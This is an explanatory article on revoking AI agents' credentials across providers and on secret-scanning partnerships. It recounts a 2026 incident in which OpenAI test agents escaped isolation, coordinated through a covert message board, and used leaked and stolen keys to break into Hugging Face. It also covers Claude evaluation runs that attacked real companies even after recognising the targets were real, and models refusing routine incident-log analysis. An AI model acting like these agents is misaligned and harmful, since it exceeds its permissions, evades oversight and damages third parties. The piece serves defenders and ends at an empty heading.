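# Revoking an AI agent's credentials across many providers in an emergency

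## What does revoking an agent's credentials do?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and the software around the model carries it out, usually by sending a request to a service run by another company. The service accepts the request only if it comes with a credential, which is a password, key, token, or any other secret or signed object that proves a right of access. Revoking a credential makes it invalid before it would have expired, so the service refuses any later request that uses it.

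Revocation therefore cancels a credential without stopping the agent. The program keeps running, the model keeps producing text, and every other credential the agent holds keeps working. An agent that does useful work tends to hold several credentials from several providers, which are the companies whose services it uses. The provider that created a credential is its issuer. Other people may be able to request or trigger a revocation, but only the issuer's systems can carry it out, and only for credentials the issuer created.

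### One agent and its credentials

Suppose a small software firm runs an agent to maintain its code. The agent rents a machine from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud host. It calls an OpenAI model to decide what to do, edits code stored in a GitHub repository, and reports its work in Slack, a workplace messaging service.

The agent rents the machine with an access key that the firm's administrator created at AWS. According to AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys*, the administrator can see the secret half of the key only when creating it, but can deactivate or delete the key at any time afterwards. The agent calls the model with an API key, a long-lived secret string that identifies the sender. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends giving each key an expiry date and says administrators can set a maximum lifetime for keys across the organisation.

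Access to the repository is harder to revoke, because GitHub lists nine types of credential that a program can use, with different lifetimes and controlled by different people. A developer may have given the agent a classic personal access token from the developer's own account. The firm's GitHub administrators cannot see or cancel that token. They can only block all classic tokens from the firm's repositories or, on a business plan with enforced single sign-on, withdraw that token's access to them. If the firm had registered the agent as a GitHub App, the agent would use installation tokens that last an hour, and the firm could deactivate all of them by uninstalling the app. Automated jobs on GitHub get a token that lasts as long as the job, and nobody can revoke it manually.

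In Slack, the agent posts with a bot token, which belongs to the app rather than to the person who installed it. Slack's *Token types* explains that the app stays installed even after the firm deactivates that person's account, so the agent can still post after the firm dismisses the employee who set it up.

| Step | Credential | Issuer | Lifetime | Who can have it cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
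| Rent a machine | Access key | AWS | Until someone switches it off or deletes it | The firm's AWS administrator |
| Call a model | API key | OpenAI | Until its expiry date, if it has one | The firm, through its OpenAI account |
| Edit code, as a developer | Classic personal access token | GitHub | Long-lived; lapses after a year without use | The developer, or anyone who finds it leaked and reports it |
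| Edit code, as an app | Installation token | GitHub | One hour | The app's owner, or the firm by uninstalling the app |
| Send messages | Bot token | Slack | None set, or 12 hours | The app's operator |

Each issuer can also revoke the credentials it issued without being asked, but it cannot revoke another issuer's. AWS, for example, cannot revoke the Slack token. Only the firm can revoke every credential in the table, and it may need one of its developers to log in and delete a personal token.

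### Access tokens, refresh tokens and signing keys

Many tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account. Before OAuth, people gave outside programs their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists revocation among the problems with this practice, because an account owner could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. Under OAuth, the issuer gives each program its own access token, which specifies what the program may do and for how long. The issuer may also provide a refresh token, which the program sends only to the issuer to get new access tokens when old ones expire.

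In an emergency, an agent's access and refresh tokens both have to be revoked, because an agent left with its refresh token can use it to get a new access token. Revoking only the refresh token can also leave the agent with access. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If an issuer doesn't support revoking access tokens, those already issued keep working until they expire.

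Most such tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012) define a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use exactly as any other possessor can. API keys work the same way. A service that receives a valid key cannot determine from the key alone whether the request came from the customer, the customer's agent, or an agent that found the key in a stranger's files.

How fast an issuer can cancel an access token depends on how the token is built. Some tokens are references that the service looks up in the issuer's records at each request, so the issuer can cancel one by changing its record. Others contain the permissions themselves and a digital signature, which the service checks without consulting the issuer. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that revoking these self-contained tokens immediately requires an extra channel between issuer and service, which their standard does not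 define. Issuers usually make these tokens short-lived instead and end access by refusing to renew them. GitHub began moving its installation tokens to a signed, stateless format in April 2026, but app owners can still revoke one before its one-hour lifetime ends.

The issuer produces those signatures with a signing key. A thief who has the key can make new valid tokens, so cancelling individual tokens won't stop them. The issuer has to replace the key, which also invalidates every honest customer's token signed with the old one.

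### What happens when an agent delegates

Agents often hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which need their own credentials. A common way to supply them is token exchange, in which the agent presents its token to the issuer and receives a new one for the sub-agent, perhaps with narrower permissions. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish delegation from impersonation. In delegation, the new token can name both the user and the agent acting for the user. In impersonation, it names only the user, so a service that receives it cannot tell the agent from the user, and an investigator cannot easily separate their requests in the service's logs.

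The exchange does not firmly link the new token to the old one. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an issuer may want revoking the old token to revoke the new one too, but they leave this to each implementation. If the software firm's agent has obtained a token for a testing sub-agent, revoking the parent's token may not stop the sub-agent.

Some token formats make the problem worse because they let the holder create a copy with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer, so the issuer has no record of it. The OpenID Foundation paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls revocation in chains of such copies "largely unsolved". As a partial remedy, it suggests limiting each credential to a fixed number of operations, which caps the harm if revocation comes late. The problem was still open in 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft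 standard from April, found no consistent way across token formats to mark that an agent is acting for a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) lists among its open questions how quickly partner organisations learn that an earlier grant is no longer valid.

### Rogue agents and hijacked agents

A hijacked agent is one that an outsider has redirected for their own purposes, through planted instructions or stolen access. In Surapani and colleagues' example of planted instructions, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to forward data or start a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The sub-agent calls the payment service with a valid credential. The service correctly verifies the caller and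 executes the order, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

A rogue agent acts outside what its operator authorised, without an outsider directing it. A payment service might receive the same request, with the same valid credential, from a rogue agent as from one directed by an outsider. Whether an outsider is directing the agent matters once somebody tries to stop it.

The owner of a hijacked agent is a victim who shares the responders' interests and will usually help. The firm in the example knows, or can find out, which four providers it signed up with, and it has administrator access to most of the accounts. The interruption also affects its own business. But an owner may be slow to respond, asleep, or unaware of credentials that an employee set up privately. Surapani and colleagues describe "shadow agents" that an organisation never registered and that may present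 only a generic key to the services they call.

A rogue agent that finds other people's keys can use them, because bearer credentials work for any holder. The operator can then revoke every credential it issued or bought for the agent, and the agent will still have working access. The owners of the remaining keys may never have heard of the operator, and revoking those keys could disrupt the owners' own services. OpenAI's *How can I delete my API key?* warns that deleting a key may halt any application that relies on it. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, OpenAI's agents entered systems that did not belong to OpenAI.

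### Revocation compared with other ways of stopping an agent

Expiry ends a credential at a time fixed in advance. It works even if nobody notices a problem, but the credential may remain valid during an emergency. According to Slack's *Using token rotation*, tokens that use Slack's renewal scheme expire after 12 hours, while those that don't use it never expire.

Rotation replaces a credential with a new one and cancels the old. For routine rotation, OpenAI advises creating the replacement, moving applications over to it, checking that it works, and only then revoking the old key. This order avoids interrupting the business, but it lets an intruder keep using the old key until the last step. If the agent can read where the firm stores its keys, it will get the replacement too.

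Suspension is a reversible block. An AWS administrator can reactivate a deactivated access key but cannot recover a deleted one. Anthropic's *API Keys* similarly lists "inactive" as a separate status from "archived" and "expired". GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* says that nobody can restore a token once it has expired or been revoked. This difference affects how readily a provider will act on a doubtful warning, because a customer loses some hours to a mistaken suspension but has to rebuild the connection after a mistaken deletion.

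Cancelling a credential can also leave the identity behind it in place. Slack's `auth.revoke` method cancels one bot token, deactivates the bot and removes it from its channels, but the app stays installed and its operator can obtain a new token. Uninstalling the app revokes all its Slack tokens. More generally, South notes that an agent that has lost its credentials may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services, and so remain a dormant threat until someone deletes those too.

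Stopping the model means that its developer refuses the agent's requests. The agent can no longer use that model to make decisions, but scripts it has already started keep running, and its keys to other services stay valid for any program that holds them, including the same agent running on a different model. Stopping the machine halts only what is running on it. Revoking the AWS key prevents the agent from renting more machines with that key, but the agent can still use the model, and machines it has already rented keep running until somebody shuts them down.

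### Cut-off time

Cut-off time is the time from an agent's first harmful act to the moment its last usable credential stops working. For a single provider it is the sum of five stages:

1. Detect: someone notices that the agent is doing harm.
2. Identify the issuer: someone works out which credential the agent is using and which provider created it.
3. Notify: the warning reaches a person or system at that provider with the power to act.
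4. Decide: the provider judges whether the warning is sound and what to cancel.
5. Take effect: the cancellation reaches every server that accepts the credential.

If the stages for provider *i* last *dᵢ*, *sᵢ*, *nᵢ*, *cᵢ* and *eᵢ*, its total time is *Tᵢ = dᵢ + sᵢ + nᵢ + cᵢ + eᵢ*, measured from the same first harmful act for every provider. The providers work in parallel, and the agent can act as long as any of its credentials works, so the time for the whole agent is *T* = max(*T₁*, …, *Tₖ*), where *k* is the number of providers.

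Take invented figures, in minutes, for the firm's agent:

| Provider | Detect | Identify | Notify | Decide | Take effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | 120 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 141 |
| Model developer | 120 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 151 |
| Code platform | 120 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 210 |
| Messaging service | 120 | 60 | 480 | 120 | 1 | 781 |

The cut-off time is 781 minutes, about 13 hours, because the warning sat in the messaging service's inbox overnight. It would still be 781 minutes if the cloud host and the model developer reacted instantly once someone detected the harm. Shortening the messaging service's notification stage to half an hour would reduce the cut-off time to 331 minutes. Each minute saved in detection takes a minute off all four totals.

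The time needed to revoke all of an agent's credentials depends on the number of providers as well as their speed. If each provider has a 95 per cent chance of finishing within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 81 per cent with four providers and about 36 per cent with twenty. Expiry also limits how long some credentials work. A one-hour token stops working within the hour even if nobody at the issuer hears of the incident, provided that the agent cannot obtain another.

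Cut-off time measures how long access lasts, not how much damage the agent does with it. A token that can only post messages may be tolerable for a day, while a key that can rent a thousand machines is not tolerable for ten minutes, so responders have good reason to revoke the most dangerous credentials first, even if that doesn't shorten the cut-off time. They may also not know every credential the agent has, because it can create new ones during the response. GitHub warns that when an organisation's owner revokes a fine-grained personal token, SSH keys (a kind of login key) created with that token continue to work. If the agent is using strangers' keys, the slowest provider may be one that nobody has yet thought to call.

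## What happened to the credentials in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems that serve Hugging Face's customers. They got much of their access from other people's credentials. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack flawed software, and had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to its commercial models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, most of the activity came from a research model the company never meant to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. The agents were rogue, since no outsider directed them.

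Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, according to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. But three outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, read the agents' own records and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

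*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also describes how the agents worked together. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave notes in Artifactory, the package store from which they installed software, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are estimates, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and gave much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable.

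Agents posted credentials on the board, so hundreds of agents could use a key that one of them had found. The key stayed on the board after that agent's run had ended.

### From May to the July 7 restart

OpenAI's agents were using strangers' Hugging Face tokens two months before the intrusion. On May 13, an agent in a training run searched Hugging Face for a missing file using a publicly exposed user token. On May 26, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a Hugging Face repository and set up a small program there that relayed web requests. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May 26 activity with the July intrusion, and says it happened in an unrelated research workload. Like the tokens the agents used in July, the May tokens were publicly exposed and still valid.

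OpenAI itself had issued another of the credentials, a login for Artifactory. Many research workloads shared this login, so OpenAI could not cancel it for one agent without cancelling it for every workload. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used the login to gain administrator access and created two administrator accounts for themselves.

The next day, June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open network services. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy agent activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the Artifactory server, which failed late on July 4.

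While recovering the server on July 5, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, nearly nine days after the agents had created their first account. OpenAI then removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent got past the isolation and reached the public internet.

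Revoking the old credentials made little difference, because the agents no longer needed them. Their new message board ran through a part of Artifactory that required no credential, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On July 9, agents also obtained anonymous access tokens, valid for one year, from the rebuilt server.

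OpenAI concedes some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI's June 27 responders had seen the board, but that information had not reached the people who could have kept the evaluations switched off.

### Credentials found and stolen, July 9 to 13

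The agents found their first outside credentials in public places and stole the later ones from Hugging Face's servers. One of the companies involved, which OpenAI's technical report identifies only as Organization 1, runs a service for storing software packages and container images.

| Time (UTC) | Credential | Where the agents got it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9, 18:14 | Login to a user's account at Organization 1 | A public archive of pasted text | Began storing files in the account at 18:59 |
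| July 10, 09:41 | 14 Hugging Face user tokens | A public data set on Hugging Face | Confirmed that they worked and posted them on the message board |
| July 11, 04:38 | Hugging Face production credentials | A Hugging Face server | Posted them on the board at 05:04 |
| July 11, 19:32 | Private key for Hugging Face's code repositories | Hugging Face's stored secrets | Marked it for later use |
| July 11, 20:18 | Key to Hugging Face's private network | Hugging Face's stored secrets | Joined the network from an outside machine on July 12 |
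| July 12, 16:18 | Database logins, a cloud account key and dozens of other companies' API keys | Servers in four cloud regions | Added them to the collection |

The agents began using the Organization 1 login 45 minutes after finding it. The account's owner had probably never heard of the evaluation. Organization 1 itself had not been breached, and to it the activity looked like a customer logging in with a valid credential and uploading files. The agents kept using the account until July 13 to store attack files, stolen data and more credentials.

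The 14 tokens should have been easier to catch. Hugging Face had issued them and was hosting the data set that exposed them, so it could have found and canceled them itself. Secret scanning, the automatic search for exposed credentials, is meant to catch this kind of leak. All 14 still worked when an agent tested them, and all allowed the holder to upload or change content. On July 11, agents used these tokens and flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data to read secrets from a production server. Those secrets were on the message board 26 minutes later.

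From then on the agents needed very little from public sources, because each set of stolen credentials led to others. Saturday, July 11, was by far their busiest day, with 7,677 of the 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives these daily counts from Hugging Face's report. By the afternoon of July 12 the agents held every type of token that Hugging Face's workplace messaging service used. They had also taken one of Hugging Face's signing keys and were using it to make valid tokens.

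The private-network key came from Tailscale, whose software links a company's machines into one network. Tailscale published its account on July 31. The key was one of 136 in a single store of secrets. It was long-lived and reusable, so it could enrol any number of machines, and the agents enrolled 181. Hugging Face therefore had to deal with those machines as well as cancel the key. Tailscale found no flaw in its software, but says that it should still have been able to prevent the misuse and that the key never needed to exist. Hugging Face reached a similar view. The extracts from its timeline that skybrian posted list short-lived credentials among the priorities for defenders.

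The agents also used at least one machine they had reached without stealing an account. This machine, which ran a customer's poorly secured program on the cloud host Modal, became their base for the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Hugging Face corrected its report to clarify that the agents had not broken into Modal itself. To shut this base down, someone had to reach the customer or persuade Modal to act against a paying customer's program.

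### How Hugging Face cut the agents off

Hugging Face found the intrusion without a warning from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits a system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts and link related ones. But noze reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, and that nothing combined them or raised their priority while it was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

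On July 13 the security team cut the agents' network access. The last action it recovered came after the cut, at 14:14 UTC, 57 hours and 36 minutes after the first theft of production secrets. The cut may not be the only reason the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already stopped early on July 12, for reasons they could not establish, and that the attack was winding down from then on.

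Cutting the network did not invalidate the stolen credentials. Copies were on OpenAI's message board and in the Organization 1 account, and anyone who found them could have tried them from another machine. Hugging Face still had to work out which credentials the agents had taken and revoke each one.

The agents had scrambled much of what they sent, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the scrambling method.

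Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending live credentials to another company during the incident.

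By July 16, Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched, and had started replacing others as a precaution. It also advised all its users to rotate their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It did not yet know which model had powered the attack or whose agents they were.

### The two rotated credentials

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached its data. Neither company yet knew that the intruder was OpenAI's software.

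At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory. The agents making these requests were attacking OpenAI's research systems, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Some of them ran on a different model from the one that had led the July 9 to 13 attack. They had found signing-key material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. The stolen key still worked six days after the earlier theft, and they used it to create a new administrator token.

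Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48 an agent had created another administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. In the first hours of July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

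The investigation led responders to the Organization 1 account, and they found Hugging Face credentials in files saved from it. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to rotate the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them during its own response.

That reply connected the two investigations. OpenAI had found the tokens among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had replaced the same tokens after seeing an intruder take them. A token is normally a long random string, so two companies are very unlikely to come across the same one by chance. The simplest explanation was that OpenAI's agents were the intruder.

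The match alone did not prove that this was a single incident, and OpenAI says only that the match made that possible. Some of the tokens the agents used had been exposed in public, where a second intruder could also have found them. But Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. A second intruder is very unlikely to have sent traffic from OpenAI's server as well.

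Accounts differ on how many of the credentials Hugging Face had already revoked. In Willison's timeline, Hugging Face replies that the credentials OpenAI found had been revoked. The later technical report says that Hugging Face had rotated two of them. If the files contained others, some may still have worked on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI's request would then have led to their revocation.

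In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Later evidence supports only part of this claim. The team did discover the attack on OpenAI's own systems internally, but it learned of that attack's link to Hugging Face by asking another company to cancel some keys.

The owners of other accounts found out even later. On July 28, 15 days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. The agents had used one of the four as a relay and another for storage, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI did not name the services and said that it would continue to notify their owners directly.

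### How long each stage took

The table uses published dates to estimate the five stages of cut-off time for the Artifactory credentials that agents misused from June 26 and the Hugging Face credentials they used in July. The Hugging Face credentials have two columns, one for Hugging Face's response and one for OpenAI's. Both columns start at 02:28 UTC on July 9, the time of the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction. Where a source gives a date without an hour, the table gives a range or a limit.

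| Stage | Artifactory credentials, OpenAI's response | Hugging Face credentials, Hugging Face's response | Hugging Face credentials, OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 4 to 28 hours | At most 4 days 12 hours | 10 days 10 hours |
| Identify the issuer | No delay: OpenAI ran the server | Finished by July 16 for credentials known to be affected | 12 to 36 hours |
| Notify | Within one company | No delay for its own tokens | Same day, July 20 |
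| Decide | About 8 days | Finished by July 16 | No delay for the two already rotated |
| Take effect | At most about 4 hours | Finished by July 16 | No delay for the two already rotated |
| Total | About 9 days | At most about 8 days | 11 to 12 days |

In June, the slow stage was deciding whether to stop the run. An alert came within about a day, but the people with the power to stop the run examined the alert and let the run continue. They had not yet found the stolen administrator access, so part of those eight days arguably counts as detection time, but they knew that agents were using a package store as a route into the network.

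Detection was the slow stage in July. More than ten days passed before OpenAI received an alert, and it then took about a day to find the Hugging Face credentials and contact Hugging Face. Without Hugging Face's own detection, the stolen credentials would have kept working for at least six more days after July 13, until OpenAI's request arrived. Even that timing depended on luck, because the alert concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Without that attack, the request would have come later or not at all.

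OpenAI says that the monitoring it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, detection would have taken about 26 hours at most, and the warning could have arrived before the agents had stolen any production secrets. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and it assumes that the person receiving the alert would have acted on it. OpenAI is also building a system that ends an evaluation automatically if the staff it alerts do not respond within a short time. That would help when an alert goes unanswered, but on June 27 a person responded to the alert and judged that the run could continue.

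### Anthropic's review of its own evaluations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check whether its own agents had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude's test instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

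Claude obtained credentials in all three incidents. In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took application and infrastructure credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and continued the attack.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Removing the package protected anyone who had not yet installed it, but the credentials Claude had already collected still worked.

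In the third incident, an unreleased test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly by reading credentials from an exposed page. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by July 24. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday, July 27, four days after the review began. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the notices went out 88 to 117 days after the first unauthorised access, depending on the date in April. Detection took up nearly all of that time, as it had at OpenAI in July.

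By the time Anthropic published its account on July 30, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access. Hugging Face had found its intruder within days, but it runs a large security operation and the intruder was taking thousands of actions a day. The organisations in Anthropic's cases, one of which was a security company, were accessed in a handful of runs that used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords. They had no reason to revoke anything until Anthropic told them.

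Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation on July 30, six days after identifying the incident. The credentials Claude had obtained would still have worked unless that organisation had changed them for some other reason.

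## How do secret-scanning partnerships get leaked keys cancelled?

Secret-scanning partnerships already let companies revoke leaked keys automatically and at scale. When a developer publishes a key on GitHub by mistake, GitHub detects it and reports it to the company that issued it. That company can cancel the key seconds later, often before the developer has noticed the mistake.

GitHub started these partnerships in 2018. GitHub (2021) counted 36 participating issuers when OpenAI joined that June, and it has since put the number at "hundreds", including AWS, Google Cloud and Meta. The email service Resend joined in July 2026, according to GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026). Lovable Labs, whose software builds apps from written descriptions, joined in August, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026).

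### From a published key to a cancelled one

GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* explains how an issuer joins. The issuer gives GitHub a pattern that matches its keys, a test account for generating samples, and a web address that can receive reports. From then on the process needs no people on GitHub's side:

1. A developer uploads a file containing a key to a public repository. GitHub also searches comments, discussions, wikis and the packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code.
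2. GitHub compares the new content with the partners' patterns.
3. If a string matches, GitHub sends the issuer a report containing the string itself, the type of key, the kind of content it appeared in and, usually, the address of the page.
4. The issuer checks GitHub's digital signature on the report, so that a stranger cannot pose as GitHub.
5. The issuer looks the string up in its own records. If the key is real, the issuer decides whether to cancel it, restrict it or only warn its owner.
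6. The issuer can tell GitHub whether the match was real, which helps GitHub to reduce false matches.

This arrangement nearly eliminates two of the five stages of cut-off time, because the key's pattern identifies the issuer and the report goes to a server that is always on. GitHub also detects the leak early, because it looks for exposed keys rather than waiting for someone to misuse them.

The decision is also easier than in most emergencies, because the issuer can check the reported key against its own records and does not have to trust GitHub's judgement. False matches are common in secret scanning. GitHub cites a 2023 comparison by researchers at North Carolina State University in which 75 per cent of its findings were real secrets, against 46 per cent for the next best tool. But a string that matches no key in the issuer's records does no harm, since there is nothing to cancel. The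 issuer cannot check a warning that an agent is misbehaving as quickly.

GitHub cannot cancel another company's key. It advises issuers to treat every key it reports as public and compromised, but lets them decide how to respond. Independent scanning companies have no more power than GitHub. GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, offers its customers a tool for revoking leaked Claude keys, but the customer must first supply an administrator's key from the same Anthropic organisation, according to GitGuardian's *Claude API Key*.

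### Keys that a scanner can recognise

GitHub recommends that issuers build their keys from a unique prefix, a long random string and a 32-bit checksum. The prefix identifies the issuer. For example, Stripe, a payments company, starts its live secret keys with `sk_live`. The issuer calculates the checksum from the rest of the key, so a scanner can repeat the calculation and discard any string whose checksum is wrong, without contacting the issuer. A random string has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing this check.

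Loose patterns produce far more false matches. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites for the keys of 14 services, then checked with each service whether the keys worked. They used TruffleHog, an open-source scanner whose pattern for GitHub tokens accepts any string of 40 hexadecimal characters. Such strings are common on web pages, and only 119 of the scanner's 1.9 million GitHub candidates worked. Telegram's keys consist of a number, a colon and a string of letters and digits, and 186 of 219 candidates worked. Success rates also fall when a scanner finds real keys that are no longer active. Only 18 per cent of the OpenAI candidates worked, but most of the others were well-formed keys that someone had already cancelled or replaced.

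A key's distinctive prefix identifies its issuer but doesn't show whether the key is secret. Truffle Security's *Google API keys weren't secrets but then Gemini changed the rules* describes how Google used one format, beginning with `AIza`, both for credentials and for public identifiers that developers could safely put in a web page. Some of the public keys then gained access to Google's Gemini models, so keys that had been harmless for years could now be used to run up charges on their owners' accounts. Truffle Security cites a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours.

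Google learned of the problem on November 21, 2025, according to Windows Report's *Hackers Could Exploit Exposed Google API Keys to Access Gemini AI*. On June 19, 2026, the Gemini service began refusing unrestricted standard keys. New keys from Google's AI Studio are a different type, limited to Gemini by default, and Google has built in a fast response to leaks.

A new issuer's keys can also leak in large numbers before scanners can recognise them. GitHub's push protection blocks uploads that contain keys, but only in formats that GitHub has added. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) attributes the 113,000 DeepSeek keys it found on public GitHub in 2025 to this lag.

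### GitLab's narrower service

GitLab, another code host, runs a similar service. According to its *Automatic response to leaked secrets*, GitLab immediately revokes its own leaked personal access tokens and emails their owners. For leaked keys from AWS, Google Cloud and Postman, which makes API-testing tools, it sends the issuer a signed report and retries if the issuer's server returns an error.

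GitLab covers much less than GitHub. It responds automatically only to leaks in public projects on its paid Ultimate plan, and only when the project runs a scan. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) describes a test of this. The blogger published an AWS key in a public GitLab project on the free plan on April 18, 2024, and neither GitLab nor AWS reacted for a week. After the blogger turned on scanning during a free trial of Ultimate, AWS restricted a newly published key within 22 seconds, so it had evidently failed to react earlier because nobody had told it about the leak.

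### What issuers do with a reported key

The main AI developers cancel exposed keys. OpenAI immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. Anthropic joined GitHub's secret-scanning programme in August 2024 (GitHub, 2024). In *API Key Best Practices*, Anthropic says it will automatically deactivate any Claude key that GitHub finds in a public repository and email the user. Buildkite, which runs automated software builds, also revokes reported tokens automatically and notifies the token's owner and the organisation's administrators.

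Other partners leave the key working. Unkey's *GitHub Secret Scanning* says that the company, which manages API keys for software developers, emails the affected users but does not disable the key, so that their production systems keep running. GitHub (2024), however, announced that Unkey would revoke reported tokens, and Unkey still promises "automatic revocation" in the description at the top of its own page. A customer who believed either statement might ignore the email and leave the leaked key in use. WorkOS, which supplies login features for business software, also only notifies the account's administrators, according to GitHub (2024).

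Revoking a key by mistake is riskier for the large cloud hosts, because a single key may keep a customer's whole business online. Google Cloud nevertheless decided to disable leaked keys by default. Liu and Martucci (2024), in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*, announced that from June 16, 2024 Google would disable any service account key, a type used by programs, that it found exposed in public. They acknowledged that this could interrupt customers' work, and Google lets customers opt out. Google still warns customers who opt out, but may disable their key only after someone uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud.

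AWS leaves the leaked key active but attaches a "quarantine policy" that blocks certain actions, then opens a support case and notifies the customer. AWS says this reduces the risk without disrupting production. The policy's stated aim is to limit fraud that leads to unauthorised charges, which is narrower than stopping an intruder.

Hercz's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials* lists the actions that the 2023 version of AWS's quarantine policy blocked, including starting machines, creating users and access keys, and deleting stored files. The policy did not block reading stored files or shutting down running machines, so an agent with a quarantined key could still copy a company's data if the key had permission to read it. Some customers add their own protection. The UK's Ministry of Justice, for example, has built an automatic response to supplement what its *IAM Exposed Credential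 Detection and Response* calls AWS's "limited quarantine policy".

Hugging Face hosts repositories and also issues its own access tokens. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey of Truffle Security explains that Hugging Face scans every upload to a public repository with TruffleHog and emails the author if it finds a working secret. It automatically revokes its own tokens only when an organisation on its paid Enterprise plan exposes them. Ayrey found 787 working Hugging Face tokens in the site's public data sets, 237 of them with permission to change content. About 700 had leaked elsewhere and reached the data sets in text collected from the web. The 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents found in July 2026 were also in a public data set.

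### Issuers against thieves

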